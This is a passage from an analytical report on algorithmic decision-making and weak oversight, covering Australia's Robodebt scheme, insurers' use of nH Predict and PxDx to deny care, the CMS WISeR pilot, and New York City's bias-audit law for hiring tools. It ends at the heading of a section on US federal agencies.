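The most plausible defense came from the compliance officials who had developed the idea. Two of them testified that DHS had "always" used averaging to calculate debts. Neither was a lawyer, and Holmes found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that the wider use of averaging would be unlawful. Holmes also could not conclude that they had meant to mislead cabinet. Marise Payne, then human services minister, had relied on the assurance in the cabinet proposal, and Holmes held that Payne was entitled to do so.

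Holmes judged Campbell and Morrison more harshly. Campbell accepted that the proposal was apt to mislead cabinet but called the failure to correct it an "oversight". Holmes concluded that Campbell had known it was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison testified that officials had described averaging as an established practice. Holmes rejected this testimony as untrue and found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared both of corrupt conduct. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading.

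Later ministers argued that the decision was not theirs to reopen. Alan Tudge, human services minister in 2016 and 2017, felt bound by what cabinet had approved. He made the online system easier to use and had staff carry out a manual step before averaging, but left averaging in place. Stuart Robert, the minister in 2019, told the inquiry that cabinet solidarity required ministers to defend government programs. Holmes replied that nothing compels ministers to make statements they have good reason to think untrue.

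DHS argued publicly that it used averaging only as a last resort and that people could always correct the figures. It also rejected the 20 percent error rate that critics had derived from its own statement that about 80 percent of the first letters had led to a debt. But DHS could not show that the debts were accurate by counting them, because averaging produced debts for people who owed nothing.

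Some recipients owed money, and a government may reasonably try to recover it. Holmes accepted that overpayments occurred, often because people found irregular earnings hard to report correctly, but doubted that many were large enough to justify pursuing people years later. Nobody knows how many of the recovered debts would still have covered the cost of collection if they had been checked against payslips.

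### What the program cost, and who answered for it

The program also failed to save money. Between the 2014–15 and 2021–22 financial years, the government budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings and achieved an estimated A$406 million. Setting up, running and dismantling the program cost about A$971 million, for a net loss of A$565 million.

The government announced in 2020 that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Victims who brought a class action received about A$112 million in 2022, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved that agreement on June 23, 2026, and the law firm administering it expected to make the first payments between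 October 2026 and March 2027. Reuters (2025) put total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure apparently includes canceled debts, since the refunds and the two settlements total about A$1.3 billion.

Two mothers testified that their sons had died by suicide after DHS pursued them for debts, and Holmes was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent reviewer decided that an investigation should go ahead. In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015,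 and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because criminal courts could not admit key statements they had made to its investigators.

### The four questions

The government wanted to save money, and Holmes found that the projected savings were a fundamental reason it put the proposal in the budget before anyone had adequately tested it.

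The safety process included advice from DSS, a budget checklist with the question "Is legislation required?", and a pilot. Tribunals and the Ombudsman could review the program once it was running. The process started in time, since the advice and the checklist came before the cabinet decision. But it had a large gap, because as of January 6, 2017, DHS had never obtained its own legal advice on averaging as the program used it.

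The two departments had strong evidence against the scheme at the time. Before cabinet decided, they had between them the legal and policy advice against averaging and the analysis in which 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the manual figures. Before the online launch, DHS also knew that most people in the pilot had not responded.

Different evidence probably would have changed the decision in March 2015, if cabinet had seen it. An honest answer on the checklist would have forced ministers to propose an unpopular law, shrink the program or drop it. When Ontario bought AI scribes, by contrast, evaluators could openly record a bad accuracy score because it could not disqualify a vendor. The Australian process could stop a proposal, so anyone who wanted Robodebt approved had a reason to leave out the legal warning. Once the program was running, evidence changed only its details until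 two recipients went to the Federal Court and the government's own lawyers could no longer defend it.

The legal advice meets the standard for an override because the brief of February 2015 is a dated document with known recipients. The override took place among the people preparing the proposal, and the cabinet committee never received the warning. The anti-corruption findings suggest that few of those people needed to act corruptly for the warning to get lost. DHS did not gather other evidence, including its own legal advice and a proper evaluation of the pilot. The compliance branch misread the Social Security Act when it wrote its proposal in June 2014. That mistake is harder to excuse after January 2015, when DSS sent DHS its objections in writing.

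## US health insurers: algorithms that cut care under a doctor's signature

In many US states, a health insurer must have one of its own doctors review a case before it can refuse to pay on medical grounds. The rule is meant to keep the insurer's interest in saving money from overriding medical judgment. Doctors at UnitedHealth and Cigna sign these refusals, but journalists and plaintiffs say that software, and targets based on it, had often determined the outcome beforehand.

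UnitedHealth's nH Predict system estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay. The company uses it in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they gain when they spend less. Post-acute care is an obvious place to save. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

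### How nH Predict estimates a stay

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, in 2020. A naviHealth care coordinator, typically a nurse or physical therapist, enters details of the patient's condition, and the software compares them with the records of about six million earlier patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the medical news outlet STAT, watched the case of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. Within minutes the software estimated that he would need 17 days of care. Dan Weissmann recounts the case in *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), an episode of the podcast he hosts, published by KFF Health News, about the STAT investigation.

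The software also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to the hospital. Early estimates are useful because a coordinator who expects a patient to leave in two weeks can order equipment and arrange home care in time.

But the estimate describes what happened to similar patients, which may differ from what this patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who builds medical algorithms, told STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. An algorithm trained on their stays will treat those early departures as normal. If naviHealth updates its database with stays it has shortened, later estimates will fall as well.

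### A target with almost no slack

Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing how naviHealth judged its coordinators. In 2022 the goal was to keep the time patients spent in nursing homes within 3 percent of the algorithm's estimate, and in 2023 the company tightened this to 1 percent. Under the 1 percent goal, if the software predicts 10 days for each of 10 patients, their stays can exceed the 100-day total by only one day. If one patient needs and gets four extra days, the other nine stays must total at least three days less than predicted for the coordinator to meet the goal.

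Averaging over many patients doesn't make such a target harmless, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the algorithm is right on average, that it predicts 17 days for each of 27 patients, and that their real needs vary independently around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 days (an assumed figure). The average need in this caseload then has a standard deviation of

5 / √27 ≈ 0.96 days

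The 1 percent target allows an overrun of only 0.17 days per patient. A coordinator who keeps every patient exactly as long as necessary will miss it by chance about 43 percent of the time. With 500 patients, the chance of missing it is still about 22 percent. To meet the target reliably, a coordinator has to send some patients home early.

Coordinators could lose their jobs for missing the target. Amber Lynch, a case manager, had a 78-year-old patient who could not climb the stairs at home after knee surgery, although the algorithm indicated he was ready to leave. Lynch's supervisor suggested teaching him to go up the stairs sitting down, but the nursing home rejected this as unsafe. NaviHealth later fired Lynch, partly for missing the 1 percent target and partly for late paperwork, which Lynch blamed on a heavy caseload. Another case manager, who had 27 patients one week and 40 in another,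 told the reporters that nobody could handle that many properly.

Employees told STAT that before the takeover the estimate had been a first guess that they could overrule. The change may have been more gradual. The Senate subcommittee obtained an nH Predict report for a patient admitted in June 2019, almost a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The estimate was 16.6 days, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. One case can't establish how common this was, but it suggests that some patients were already losing coverage when the estimated time ran out.

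### What the doctor decides, and when

UnitedHealth has consistently denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the division that owns naviHealth, calling the tool "a guide" for providers and families. The Online News Association's *Denied by AI*, an award page for the STAT series, reports that the company told the reporters the same thing while employees risked being fired for departing from the tool's estimate.

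UnitedHealth Group gives the fullest version of its account in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at the company. According to the filing, the director examines the patient's records, applies Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict.

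Both this account and STAT's could be true. The filing also states that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director. The estimate can therefore affect the timing of reviews, and the target gives the coordinator a reason to refer the case rather than extend the stay. Even if the physician never sees the estimate and judges each case honestly, a patient whose case is referred more often has more chances to lose coverage. Many of the criteria are also open to interpretation, so two honest physicians could decide the same case differently.

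Gloria Bent told a Senate committee how repeated reviews affected her husband Gary's care. He entered a nursing home after brain surgery, unable to walk. A naviHealth coordinator gave the family a discharge date before the staff had assessed him. NaviHealth issued its first denial in July 2022, after he had been there for a month, and Gloria won the appeal. A second denial came a week later, and she won again. A third came four days after that, and she lost the appeal. Gary went home with a fever, entered a hospital with meningitis the next morning, and died some months later. The testimony does not establish that the discharge caused his death. Winning an appeal is strong evidence that a patient still needs care, but in the Bents' case it could delay the next denial by only a few days.

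naviHealth had a real problem to solve. Nursing homes earn more when patients stay longer, and investigators had found facilities keeping people longer than necessary. Herman said many naviHealth employees believed they were doing the right thing by helping patients get home sooner. A forecast can help find unnecessary days, but a target tied to the forecast also cuts necessary ones, and the coordinator has little incentive to tell them apart.

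### What the Senate figures measure

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7 percent of requests for admission to post-acute care in 2019. The Senate subcommittee found that the rate rose to 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, it rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent over the same period. The company's refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the increase would not have shown up in the totals that insurers had to report to regulators.

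These figures count prior authorization denials, which are refusals to admit a patient, though they are often cited as evidence against nH Predict. The staff targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. But nH Predict was more closely connected to prior authorization than the company has sometimes suggested. An internal presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient was still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that this was an error if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions. The company stated in a 2026 court filing that coordinators had not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some part before then.

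The timing fits several explanations. UnitedHealthcare moved management of post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, so 2022 was the first full year under naviHealth. The pandemic also disrupted admissions, but a return to normal would have brought the rate back to around 9 percent, not 23.

The company was also testing a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to the minutes of a committee that considered the model in early 2021, tests had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", because reviewers found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month. The extra denials may have been correct, but the software changed the results even though people made every denial.

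The clearest evidence of motive comes from a competitor, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. CVS calculated that refusing prior authorization for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. When it tested a model designed to maximize approvals, it found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases. In 2022 CVS set aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

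### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors, which UnitedHealth denies.

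The complaint is the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients allegedly appealed. At those rates, 20 of every 10,000 patients denied coverage would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 denials would not be reviewed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The 0.2 percent figure may not describe nH Predict, since PBS News Hour reported the same appeal rate for 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021.

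A federal inspector general's study checked a sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. It found that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules. That rate covers many insurers and types of care, so it can't be applied directly to nH Predict. But it is a better guide to how often insurers deny care wrongly than the share of appeals that succeed, which was more than 80 percent for Medicare Advantage in 2023.

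In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise, which may depend on what counts as a doctor's decision.

The case may produce some of the missing evidence on motive. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's design goals and on the savings it expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth. The company must also produce performance evaluations of post-acute care coordinators going back to November 2017, and records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over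 the source code. The order defers the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

On September 1, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to October 14. The amendment adds a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had opposed the amendment in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), since one of their measures of damages is the amount members overpaid in premiums. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action.

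### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), is much simpler. It is a list of tests and treatments matched with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for them. When a bill doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, who can sign many denials at once. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that approving 50 denials took ten seconds.

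Doctors spending 1.2 seconds on each case could issue 300,000 denials in 100 hours. At five minutes per case, the same number would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna knew how fast its doctors worked because it sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

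Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, explained the economics to ProPublica. An ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills than to examine them. PxDx removed most of that cost. Cigna also estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. If it denies a $350 claim and every appeal succeeds, it still keeps an average of

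0.95 × $350 = $332.50

before the cost of handling appeals. Even if every denial were wrong, the system would save money.

Cigna replied that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the company built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they deny payment rather than care. That is true, and it makes PxDx less dangerous than a system that can end a nursing home stay.

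In 2014, Cigna decided to add a test for nerve damage to the list. Faster payment doesn't explain the decision, because Cigna was already paying every claim for the test without review. A company presentation had predicted that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year, save about $2.4 million, and "create a negative customer experience".

Muney's own defense is more convincing. He said the list identified care that Cigna considered unnecessary or harmful and had a right to refuse, and that having a doctor read each file would only add expense. This is reasonable if the list is so accurate that a patient's records could never change the decision, but they did for Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna. Cigna denied his $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial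 because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer read his records and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

PxDx is therefore an example of ceremonial compliance. The doctor's signature satisfies a rule that a doctor must review the claim, but a doctor who does not open the file cannot find a reason to disagree. The evidence was in the patient's records, and Cigna designed the process so that nobody would look at them. A former executive who helped conceive the program said some executives had wondered whether the method was legal, and that Cigna's legal department had approved it.

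According to ProPublica, a House committee later asked Cigna for documents, noting that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80 percent of those appeals. Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in California, alleging that the company failed to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. Potter listed the case as still active in September 2026.

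### Laws that require a clinician to decide

A law that requires only that a clinician make the decision would do little about either system, because both insurers can show that a doctor signed. Some rules also specify what the doctor must consider. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in evaluating cases, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who merely approved the software's output would have difficulty complying. Such a rule covers PxDx, but to enforce it, a regulator must find out how long reviews take and whether anyone opened the file.

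California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires insurers' tools to consider a patient's own medical history and not rely solely on group data, which addresses the weakness of estimates based on similar patients. However, federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth uses nH Predict.

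The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the federal rules there. After the STAT series, more than fifty members of Congress wrote to CMS asking for closer oversight (Ziegler 2026, Columbia Law Review). In February 2024 CMS told insurers that AI may help predict a patient's length of stay but they must base coverage decisions on the individual's circumstances. The Senate subcommittee objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the decision. CMS had also declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used in prior authorization, reasoning that the benefit did not justify the extra work.

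A 1 percent target could remain legal under all of these rules because it applies to coordinators, who don't deny care themselves, and influences which cases a doctor sees and how soon. A regulator would need the staff evaluations to detect it, and the Lokken plaintiffs obtained those only through a court order, more than two years after they sued.

### WISeR: paying reviewers from the savings

In January 2026 CMS extended this kind of review to traditional Medicare, which had seldom required prior authorization. Traditional Medicare handled fewer than 400,000 prior authorization requests in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. CMS planned to run the new pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to review requests for a short list of treatments,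 including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. If a doctor doesn't request approval in advance, the claim goes through review before Medicare pays.

Under WISeR, CMS pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they avert. If the share were 10 percent, refusing a $10,000 implant would earn the company $1,000, and approving it would earn nothing. Medical associations and members of Congress objected to this incentive before the pilot began. It is more direct than the incentive UnitedHealth's coordinators had to save money, which came through their performance goals.

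CMS included several safeguards when it announced the program in June 2025. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, and the companies' payments also depend on quality measures. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The pilot excludes emergency care and treatments whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. CMS also chose treatments with a record of waste. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, for example, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that is hard to explain by medical need.

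The exclusions and quality measures are the more promising safeguards, because they limit the harm a wrong refusal can do and can make refusals less profitable. The clinician requirement is weaker, since Cigna's doctors met a similar one in 1.2 seconds per case. The right to resubmit helps only patients whose doctors use it, and few people appealed under either of the older systems. Independent doctors could test WISeR by reviewing a random sample of its refusals, including those nobody challenged.

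## New York City's law on hiring algorithms: audits that employers could opt out of

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use software to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year and must publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

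### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. DCWP's final rules, published with the statute in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), define that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

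Coverage therefore depends on the employer's procedure as well as on the software. If a tool's score counts for 40 percent of a hiring decision, and an interview and work experience for 30 percent each, the law covers the tool. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30 percent and raises the interview's to 40, the same tool is exempt. The score may still decide who gets the job when the candidates interview about equally well.

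An employer with a covered tool must post on its website a summary of an audit less than a year old. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the rules do not require the employer to offer one. Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Vendors, who build most of these tools, have no duties under the law.

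### A ratio with no pass mark

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, the first group's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but a ratio above or below 0.8 does not alone determine whether an employer has broken the law.

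Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. DCWP's guidance to employers confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rules include a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, giving the women a ratio of 0.33. With so few people, chance could explain part of the gap, but this law would let an employer keep using the tool even with the same ratio among thousands of applicants.

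For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that employers often set a different cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of interview rates is 6 / 14, or 0.43.

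### Silence that outsiders can't interpret

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Eighteen audits would mean 90 percent compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 9 percent if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit may not use a hiring algorithm, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may also be waiting for an auditor,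 withholding a bad result, sending notices by email, or hiding the documents in an obscure part of its website.

Many employers seem to have decided that the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said so. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A low published ratio could be used as evidence by the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer. The maximum fine for using one tool unlawfully every day for a year is about $547,500, and Wright and colleagues argue that a federal discrimination case can cost much more. They add that several auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, but it may have done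 so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

The students gathered this evidence within about four months of the start of enforcement. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, but it also included employers already known to have published audits, which probably made publication look more common than it was.

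### What the auditors encountered

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it ineffective, and several blamed the narrow definition of a covered tool. Civil society groups had warned DCWP that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt. Software vendors and other industry commenters wanted the words kept, and DCWP kept them.

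Covered employers did not always have the data an audit needs, because vendors often held it and were reluctant to share it, sometimes citing nondisclosure agreements. The rules also let auditors choose which data to test. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed half the people were women because about half the national population is. DCWP prohibits auditors from using such inferred data.

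Auditors disagreed about their own independence. The law prohibits them from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but many worked for clients they already knew, and some also sold those clients advice. Two interviewees pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit.

These interviews are also early evidence, from the first six months of enforcement. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined. Those who accepted stood to gain from a larger and better-defined market for their services, but their complaints about missing data also appear in the published audits.

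### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, published in 44 reports by 31 organizations. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. These results differ less than they seem to, because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios. An audit that covers every category contains 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations). The top group in each set always has a ratio of 1, so only 20 can fall below 0.8. If ratios did so at random at the rate of nine in 386, nearly 40 percent of complete audits would contain at least one. The 53 percent figure also shows that some employers published unfavorable results.

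The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, but do not specify how to create it. About 16 percent of the reports relied on test data. In at least one of them, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting impact ratios revealed nothing about the tool's effects.

Other auditors divided by the wrong group's selection rate. The formula requires them to divide by the rate of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54 percent of audits had at least one that did. Dividing by a lower rate can make a disparity look smaller. For example, a group with a 30 percent selection rate has a ratio of 0.6 against a group at 50 percent, but 0.83 against a group at 36 percent.

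The most common problem was missing information, since 83 percent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could change the results. If an auditor knows that a tool selected s of n applicants from a group, and x other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies within these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

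Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 percent of applicants in the group it selected most often. The reported ratio would be 0.9. If 50 more applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 if all 50 were Black and rejected, or as high as 1.27 if all 50 were Black and selected. Under the extreme assumption that all unidentified applicants belonged to one group, 70 percent of the audits' ratios could have been below 0.8. Even if the unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28 percent could have been below 0.8. These figures show how uncertain the audits are, but they are not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

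### Two complaints in two years

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its guidance told people to call 311, the city's information line, and asked them to include the tool's name and type. Applicants who had received no notice would rarely know these details.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that DCWP received two complaints in that period and that the city correctly routed only three of the state auditors' 12 test calls. It also reports that DCWP reviewed 32 companies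 and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential ones.

The difference between 1 and 17 is more informative than the number of complaints. Few complaints could mean few violations, but two reviewers of the same companies should reach similar results. Employers' freedom to declare themselves exempt can't fully explain DCWP's poor record, because the state auditors worked under the same definition.

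DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI has a stake in stricter enforcement because it produced about a fifth of the audit reports in the 2025 study. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who advise employers, also took the criticism seriously, telling employers in August that the Comptroller had found "significant enforcement gaps".

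In 2026, DCWP got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the department's budget and staff. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it discusses that power under the city's general consumer protection law. A regulator that can demand internal documents could find out how much weight a score has, which the Cornell students had no way to do.

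### Which gap better enforcement would close

Local Law 144 has produced both kinds of decoupling. An employer that uses a covered tool without an audit fails to put the policy into practice. The city also failed to do so when its 311 line misdirected calls and DCWP overlooked problems in its reviews. More staff and larger fines could narrow these gaps between policy and practice.

They would do little about the gap between means and ends, because the law, like Ontario's scoring of AI scribes, has no result that disqualifies a tool. An employer can hire an auditor, post an impact ratio of 0.33 on time, notify every applicant and keep using the tool. The employer has then fully complied, but applicants are no better protected unless the published ratio leads to a lawsuit or embarrasses the employer into making a change.

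An employer that gives a score less weight to escape the law fits neither description. If recruiters actually rely on the score less, the law has changed how they decide, even though no audit takes place. If only the written procedure changes, the employer has avoided the audit in a way that appears legal. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart, because the employer posts no audit on its website in either.

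### Audit washing, and the case for keeping audits

Critics warn of "audit washing", using an audit to make a system look safer or fairer than the audit can show. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Every result in another report was marked in green, though the report was based entirely on test data. One auditor gave "pass" judgments to tools even though demographic data was missing for most applicants, and none of its published audits recorded a failure.

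The study documents the claims but doesn't show whether anyone believed them. The danger is that courts and regulators will believe them, as judges did when they accepted employers' grievance procedures as proof of fair treatment, a pattern Edelman calls legal endogeneity. Reformers could give employers less reason to hide bad results by protecting them from liability when they publish. But that protection would turn the audit into a legal defense, and a defense based on random test data would be worse than no audit.

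A growing audit industry could also weaken the requirements. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that traditional auditing firms may reduce ambitious audits of online platforms in the EU and Britain to standardized routines. In New York, however, Groves and colleagues found that the big management consultancies were not doing the city's required audits, and that the smaller firms doing them had no common standard for what an auditor should do.

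One argument for keeping audits is that outsiders would otherwise know little about how hiring algorithms behave. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, argue that audits have been uniquely helpful in showing what algorithms do in practice. Even New York's flawed reports show that many hiring tools have ratios below the EEOC's rule of thumb, and they gave researchers enough detail to expose the random scores. Rejected applicants can also use the reports in court.

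Audits may also lead employers to change their own practices. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through "the stages of grief", from insisting that the data was wrong to accepting the result. The same auditor said the audits led clients to document their systems, and another said this helped staff see that they could have a say in how the company used AI. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticism, consider this the law's most promising effect, and one employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This evidence comes from auditors' accounts of the value of their own work and from a single company, so it shows that audits can influence employers' decisions but does not establish how often they do.

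Abandoning a tool may also fail to reduce discrimination, because recruiters may be more biased than the software they replace. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 has good reason to drop it if its recruiters achieve 0.9 without it, but not if they achieve 0.5. Local Law 144 does not require employers to calculate this ratio for their recruiters.

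## US federal agencies: many approvals, few reported safeguards

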